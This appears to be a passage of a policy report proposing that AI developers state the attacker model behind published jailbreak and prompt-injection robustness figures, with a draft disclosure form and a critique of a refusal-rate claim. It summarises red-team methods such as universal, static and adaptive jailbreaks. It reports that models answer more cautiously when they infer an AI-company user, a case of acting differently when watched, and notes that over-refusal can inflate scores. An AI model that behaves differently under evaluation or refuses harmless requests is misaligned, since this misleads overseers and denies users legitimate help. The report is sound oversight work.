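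The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and the companies have no duty to publish them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may audit or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. She wants reports to state which safeguards the assessors examined, what they excluded and the limits of their findings. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real. Her list would cover part of the access field and leave out adaptivity and attempts.

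Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might still be able to act, because it has often treated a company's broken public promise as deceptive. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but did not mention the FTC.

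A separate federal program for vetting models before release might require more detail, but outsiders can't check whether it does. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and would share it only with a select group of companies.

The most promising part of the accord for this purpose is the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. At one of those meetings, they could agree on a common line for describing the attacker, without waiting for a regulator.

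### Standards bodies

NIST has already published much of the vocabulary needed to state an attacker model. Its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes attackers who can only send queries from those who control the model or its training data. The classification has no category for the number of attempts, and the report doesn't recommend a format for publishing results.

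NIST's experiments show why an attacker model should include the number of attempts. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute reported tests of prompt injection against an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that red-teamers developed for the test succeeded 81% of the time. In another comparison, giving the attacker 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The institute recommended that testers adapt their attacks to new systems and consider repeated attempts.

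A year later NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The guide would be a logical place for the attacker fields, though it wouldn't naturally cover a team of experts who improvise for 100 hours, because that isn't an automated test. NIST's guidance is also voluntary.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint project on red teaming, part 7 of their AI testing series, ISO/IEC 42119. It is the most direct match for this report's subject. However, international standards take years to develop. ISO also usually charges for copies, so a buyer might have to pay to find out what an attacker class meant.

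The UK government consulted on AI security in 2024 and planned to turn a voluntary code into a global standard, according to its *Government response on cyber security for AI*. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a European standard based on that code. ISC2's *UK Software Security AI Codes of Practice* (2025) lists the code's 13 principles, which include evaluating threats, documenting models and prompts, and testing.

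The ETSI standard doesn't specify how to report a test, so a developer could follow it fully and still publish a percentage without stating the attacker model it assumes. But the standard, which ETSI publishes for free, already requires developers to analyze threats and test their systems before release, and recommends that they share their findings with the organizations that run those systems.

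### The gaps and the cheapest way to fill them

"Partly" in the table means that the instrument covers some of the field or could require it on a reasonable reading.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Adaptivity | Turns and attempts | Access | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Partly | Partly | Partly | For most Annex III systems |
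| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | No | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Summary at most |
| SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | No | No | No | Summary |
| FTC deception law | Almost any company | If the omission misleads | If the omission misleads | If the omission misleads | No routine disclosure |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No | No | No | No |
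| NIST AI 100-2 | Nobody | Partly, as terms | No | Yes, as terms | Not applicable |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | No | No | No | No |

The EU Code of Practice would be the easiest place to add the rule. Its signatories already have to tell the AI Office how they ran their tests, so they would mostly need to copy a line or two from a confidential report into a public one. Two changes would be enough. The section on safety measures could include the Security Goal's sentence about threat actors, so that developers would have to name the misusers they guard against as well as the thieves. The section on public summaries could require the attacker fields beside every safety figure. Neither change needs new legislation, because the AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of such codes.

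If NIST or ETSI published a short definition of the fields, the effect would extend to California, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their public frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers would have to address the definition, though they could explain why they don't follow it. They can use one framework for both the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53.

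This route would still miss most prompt injection figures, because both the Code and SB 53 concentrate on catastrophic or systemic risks. For those figures, the FTC could, also without a new law, publish guidance listing the test conditions it considers material. The guidance would cover both a small company selling a browser agent and the developer of the model inside it.

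## Writing, checking and evading the rule

Whoever adopted the rule, whether the EU's AI Office, the FTC or a state legislature, would have to write it precisely enough to enforce. A workable version could have six clauses:

1. **Trigger.** A developer must attach an attacker statement to any safety figure it publishes, and to any claim that one system resists misuse or manipulation better than another.
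2. **Content.** The developer fills in every field on a standard form. If it doesn't know an answer, it writes "not recorded".
3. **Placement.** The statement goes beside the figure wherever the developer publishes it, including in advertisements and social media posts.
4. **Strongest test.** A developer that has tested the same system against a stronger attacker must publish that result with equal prominence.
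5. **Records.** The developer keeps its prompts, logs and grading decisions for five years and shows them to the regulator on request.
6. **Enforcement.** A developer has ten working days to complete an incomplete statement. It pays a fine if it misses the deadline or knowingly publishes a false statement.

The rule covers comparisons because a developer could otherwise avoid it by replacing "91.5%" with "significantly more robust". It doesn't cover capability scores or general reassurances such as "we take safety seriously", which nobody could test. Outside researchers are exempt, since a legal duty might discourage them from publishing bad news. But a developer that repeats an outside researcher's result in its own marketing has to attach the attacker-model statement.

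The form should accept only numbers and choices from a list.

| Field | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Fixed in advance; tuned on other systems; revised after this system's replies; designed around this system's defenses (and what changed as a result) |
| Turns | The maximum per attempt |
| Attempts | The maximum per goal, plus any practice beforehand in hours, queries or computing time |
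| Access | The interface, what the attacker could set or see, and what it knew about the defenses |
| Safeguards | Each one by name, on or off |
| Test details | Goal set, grader, attack source, model version and sample size |

Words such as "sophisticated" and "realistic" aren't on the list because two developers could use them for very different attackers. Developers can enter "not recorded" on the form, because those without an answer may invent one if they have to give one, and buyers can draw their own conclusions from a gap.

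The strongest-test clause needs a definition of "stronger". One attacker could count as stronger than another if it had at least as much of every item on the form and more of at least one. Some pairs of attackers can't be ranked this way, for example if one had more attempts and the other had more access. In that case the developer could choose which result to publish.

Attack transcripts and the details of successful jailbreaks would go only to the regulator, much as device makers send the FDA more than they publish. OpenAI already does something similar. The safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card publicly summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI withheld some of that report because attackers could use it.

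A clerk or a simple program could check that a statement is complete. Checking that it is true requires access to the logs, and the regulator would probably audit a sample of statements and investigate complaints. Outside testers are most likely to notice a false statement, but many aren't free to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic impose broad confidentiality agreements in their reward programs for biological and chemical jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want exceptions that let testers inform governments. The rule could create such an exception by voiding any agreement that stops a tester from reporting a false attacker statement to the regulator.

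A modest fine for breaking the rule would probably improve compliance more if regulators imposed it routinely than a large fine they never imposed. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials, and had posted them at all for only 64%. The government could fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

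### The 91.5% claim

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra "refuses 91.5% of requests" on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the system card two days later. The table shows the form filled in using both.

| Field | Announcement | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity | Missing | Fixed prompts |
| Turns per attempt | Missing | Missing, probably one |
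| Attempts per goal | Missing | Missing |
| Practice beforehand | Missing | Attackers aimed at earlier GPT models; budget missing |
| Attacker's access and knowledge | Missing | Missing |
| Safeguards | Implied: the model's own training | Production safeguards off |
| Goal set | Cyber | Cyber; no name or version |
| Grader | Missing | Missing |
| Attack source | Missing | AI attackers, half of the prompts from one held out of Astra's training |
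| Sample size | Missing | Missing, but 95% intervals given |

The intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol. If OpenAI calculated them in the usual way, the test had roughly 350 prompts. OpenAI presumably knows this number and most of the other missing answers.

With the information now public, the rule would produce a sentence like this:

> GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of fixed prompts that AI attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Production safeguards were off, and the number of attempts per goal was not stated.

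This sentence changes how a reader should use the figures. The public product also has the production safeguards, so a criminal using the same prompts there should succeed less than 8.5% of the time. But the drop in failures from 41% to 8.5% probably overstates the improvement, because the attackers had targeted Astra's predecessors. Neither figure shows how Astra would perform against someone who kept revising the attack. OpenAI ran an adaptive test over several turns and charted the results in the card. If that test covered cyber requests, the strongest-test clause would require OpenAI to report its result beside the 91.5%.

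Even the completed form would leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts and the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. A rule for refusal rates should also require the share of harmless requests the model allows, which SecureBio's biology test of Astra reports. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

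### How developers could get around it

A developer could test against amateurs and truthfully say so, just as the Windows 2000 certificate assumed non-hostile users. Hospitals did something similar when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that the reports helped match patients to hospitals, but also led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients. On balance, patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. An AI developer can choose which attackers to test against more easily than a surgeon can choose patients.

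The strongest-test clause stops a developer from hiding a bad result behind a better one, but it also gives developers a reason not to run the harder test. The regulator could require developers who skip it to print "no adaptive test" beside the figure, which would embarrass a company whose rivals had run one, but the regulator would have to prescribe a strong test to guarantee that developers ran one.

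Another risk is boilerplate. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, examined American companies' annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific, and new disclosure requirements explained most of the added length. Those requirements mostly called for prose. Boilerplate is harder to write in a box that accepts only a number. A developer could still make one trivial revision to its prompts and tick "revised after this system's replies", but an auditor could catch that in the logs.

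The most serious weakness is that a developer can avoid the rule by publishing nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of the theory that silence backfires because buyers assume the worst about a company that keeps quiet. Players with unfavorable information often withheld it, and the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough of the silence. Buyers of AI systems may know more than these players did, but the result is a reason not to rely on buyers being suspicious.

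Developers also have legal reasons not to disclose their attacker model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because the records could help someone prove negligence. A precise attacker statement would be such a record, and a developer that wrote "no adaptive test" might later have to explain to a jury why it hadn't run one.

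The comparison trigger would cover some companies that replaced numbers with adjectives. To cover the rest, the regulator could require the largest developers to publish a few specified figures with each release, such as one for jailbreaks and one for prompt injection. This would require more of developers than the original proposal, but without it the rule could leave the public with fewer figures than it has now.

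### What it could cost, and whom it would reach

Filling in the form's fields would give real attackers little help, though developers may object that it shows them what nobody tested. Someone who reads that OpenAI used fixed prompts learns that revising a prompt might work, which anyone attacking a chatbot would try anyway. A list of untested languages or file formats would be more useful to an attacker, so it belongs in the confidential records. Timm and colleagues made a similar division in FAR.AI's report on four leading models. They published their results and their definition of a static attack but withheld operational details, and offered the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

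The main burden on small developers would be measuring the grader's error rate. If checking a reply takes five minutes, checking 300 takes 25 hours, which is far more of a strain for a company of four people than for OpenAI. The rule could let small companies write "grader errors not measured" instead. In the clinical trial study, sponsors with many trials were far more likely to comply than those with few, so small AI companies would probably also need a simple form and some help. Many of them build on a larger developer's model and could copy its statement, as long as they kept the same safeguards on.

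The form's categories will go out of date, and FAR.AI's results show how quickly the figures can too. An expert found ten attacks that reliably got help with biological weapons from Grok 4.3, and none that did so from its successor, Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas of misuse, Grok 4.5 was vulnerable to about as many attacks as Grok 4.3, or more. Each statement should therefore give the test date and the exact model version.

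The law could contain only the duty to state an attacker model and leave the form, including its categories, to a standards body that reviews it every year. Companies can agree on definitions quickly when they have a reason to. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, reportedly over a cyber jailbreak. By early August, Anthropic had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to publish a common scale for the severity of such jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

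The best-supported objection is that people don't read disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) reviewed disclosure laws in many fields and concluded that they rarely work.

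Supporters of disclosure often cite the letter grades that Los Angeles restaurants began posting in their windows in 1998. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. But in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that better data didn't support this result. A huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grading began, and admissions then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

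An attacker statement therefore can't be counted on to change what ordinary users do. The case for it depends on a smaller group that already reads system cards, including corporate security teams, journalists, competitors and regulators. One of them can warn thousands of others. The statement is also just a line beside a number, much shorter than a software license. None of the studies above tested a disclosure quite like this one, so it is only a reasonable guess that it would affect expert readers.

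### Prescribing the attacker instead

Under a prescribed test, every system would face the same attacker, and readers could compare scores without studying a form. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-built attacks, all made from 67 common jailbreak techniques, on leading models from four companies. They called an attack "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

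| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They tried only the attacks that worked on at least half of these on a larger set, and then tested those that passed that stage on all 72. They used automated graders to identify successes. A human check of 600 results showed that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 385 and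 0.

The dollar figures are more informative than a success rate because they account for the number of attempts. But they are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues present them as a way to compare models, not as market prices. The researchers found no working attack on Fable 5 or Sol, so they could calculate only a minimum cost for each.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard makes this test a minimum requirement. It calls for safeguards that prevent any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI says that failing proves a model's safeguards aren't state of the art, but that a model that passes may still be insecure.

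Passing proves little because this version covers only static attacks. Sol shows why this limit matters. It came through all 1,500 attacks, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has elicited help with cyberattacks from the same model. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, so he has no obvious reason to play down its test.)

A prescribed test also loses value as developers prepare for it. FAR.AI showed the companies its full report before publication so that they could fix the problems. That was responsible, but if the next edition used the same attacks, it would partly measure how well the companies had fixed those specific weaknesses. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard periodically. A government agency would also have to revise its test, probably through a slower process.

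Attacker statements would still be necessary if a regulator prescribed a test. Readers can interpret FAR.AI's zeros correctly only because the report specifies that the test used 1,500 static attacks through the developer's programming interface. A regulator could require one common test as a baseline, and attacker statements for any other safety claims a developer chose to publish.

### If skilled attackers can't be stopped

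In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026), who co-wrote the IETF's 2003 guidelines on describing attackers, doubts that refusals and filters can stop the most capable attackers. The July 2026 working draft grants that guardrails are "modestly effective" on models that run on the developer's own servers. But a skilled user can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is public, and remove its protections with little loss of the model's ability.

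He concludes that governments should concentrate on the harm that follows misuse. For chemical and biological weapons, that means controlling the ingredients and watching for suspicious orders. For hacking, it means fixing the software that hospitals, power companies and other critical services depend on.

If he is right, a refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra measures how hard Astra is to misuse but is a poor guide to how much misuse there will be, because an attacker who fails with Astra may succeed with a downloaded model. A 99% refusal rate would then reassure the public more than it should, even with a complete attacker statement beside it.

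The argument is weaker where the best closed models can do things that open ones can't. Rescorla accepts that attackers who turn to open models need their own computers and get somewhat worse results. For the most dangerous abilities, a delay of several months could give defenders time to fix their software. Guardrails also stop people who lack the skill or patience to go elsewhere, and these people far outnumber expert attackers.

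It hardly applies to prompt injection. A thief who wants to trick someone's AI agent into sending money has to defeat the agent that person uses, so a weaker model elsewhere doesn't help. For agents, Rescorla advises assuming that the model may do the worst thing possible and limiting what it can reach. A company following that advice would still want to know how often attacks succeed, because that affects how much it can let the agent do.

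Rescorla's paper has a section on who might attack an AI system and what they want, and he calls such a description necessary before examining a system's security, so he isn't arguing against stating the attacker. His argument suggests that anyone publishing a misuse figure should name the attackers it doesn't cover, for example "does not apply to users who can run an open-weight model of similar ability". The same argument is a reason to keep the rule cheap, because money spent perfecting refusal statistics can't go toward securing hospitals.

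### What auditors could verify

Some of the form is easy to audit and some of it is close to impossible.

| Question | How an auditor could check | Likely confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many turns and attempts did the attacker have? | Count them in the logs | High, if the logs are complete |
| Did the attack change in response to the system? | Compare successive attacks | High |
| Which safeguards were on? | Inspect the settings and repeat some attacks | Fairly high |
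| Did the grader judge correctly? | Reread a sample of replies | Fairly high, with the right experts |
| Did the developer leave out a worse result? | Search records and interview staff | Low |
| Would the system act the same way for a real attacker? | Repeat some attacks from ordinary accounts | Uncertain |

For the 91.5% claim, an auditor could probably reread every reply Astra gave. At five minutes each, 350 replies would take about 29 hours.

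Finding a result that a developer has left out is much harder. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer can mention a test that nobody wrote up. The regulator could also make developers register important tests before running them, so an auditor would notice a missing result.

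The last question in the table has become harder to answer. In August, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that this no longer shows up in newer models' written reasoning. A refusal rate measured by a developer's own staff could therefore be slightly too high even if every entry on the form was correct.

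Auditors' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They could publish their findings, but the company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such an arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and she expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

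OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication is sensible for a dangerous jailbreak, but there is no good reason to delay correcting a false attempt count. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work as "embedded assessors". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders the same access as employees, but researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

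*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research.

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. There is still no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, and Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Attacker statements would be a good first thing to audit because they are narrow. An auditor can count attempts in a log without first deciding what makes an AI system safe.

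### Mandate, voluntary standard or neither

The strongest argument for a legal mandate is that the developers who most need to disclose their attacker model have the least reason to do so voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish part of it in their system cards, though with gaps like those behind the 91.5% figure. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks in models from SpaceXAI and Google, and both companies exclude jailbreaks from the programs through which outsiders report security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced chemical weapons instructions, and got only an automated reply. A company that ignores such an email seems unlikely to adopt a voluntary form that makes it look bad. A mandate would also protect careful developers from competitors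 who advertise better results from easier tests.

In the United States, a mandate would have to survive a free-speech challenge. Since the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision in 1985, governments have generally been able to require advertisements to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The number of attempts in a test seems to qualify, but a statement about whether the attacker was "realistic" might not. Courts also might not treat a system card as advertising, so the outcome is uncertain.

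Supporters of a voluntary standard can reply that nobody yet knows the right form. Researchers still disagree about what "adaptive" means, and a legislature that chose a definition now might choose badly and take years to correct it. Companies can move fast, as they did with the severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, and the accord's signatories already plan to meet regularly about standards. Large customers could do much of the enforcing by refusing to consider figures that lack an attacker-model statement, as many hospitals do with medical devices that lack the security form. A voluntary standard also gives developers less reason to stop publishing, because a mistake on the form wouldn't lead to a fine.

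This case is strongest for figures that companies use to sell products to other companies, such as prompt injection rates, because those buyers have knowledge and bargaining power. It is weaker for jailbreaks that help someone build a weapon, because the victims aren't customers and can't refuse to buy. How quickly Anthropic published the severity scale is also ambiguous evidence, since it did so only after the government had taken its product off the market.

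The case for neither starts with deception law, which already covers the worst omissions. A new form would add to a long list of disclosures with little proven effect on ordinary readers, and it could make a weak test look official. Developers might respond by publishing less. Independent testing seems to produce better information. Although no law required it, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies, and its report gave the public an independent comparison that no developer's own statement could provide. On this view, governments should pay for more such tests, protect the researchers who run them and follow Rescorla's advice to limit the damage when safeguards fail.

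That would be a good use of public money with or without a disclosure rule. But outsiders can't repeat every test in a 200-page system card, and they often can't switch off the safeguards to test the model alone. Readers would still depend on the developer to say how it got the figures that outsiders can't reproduce.
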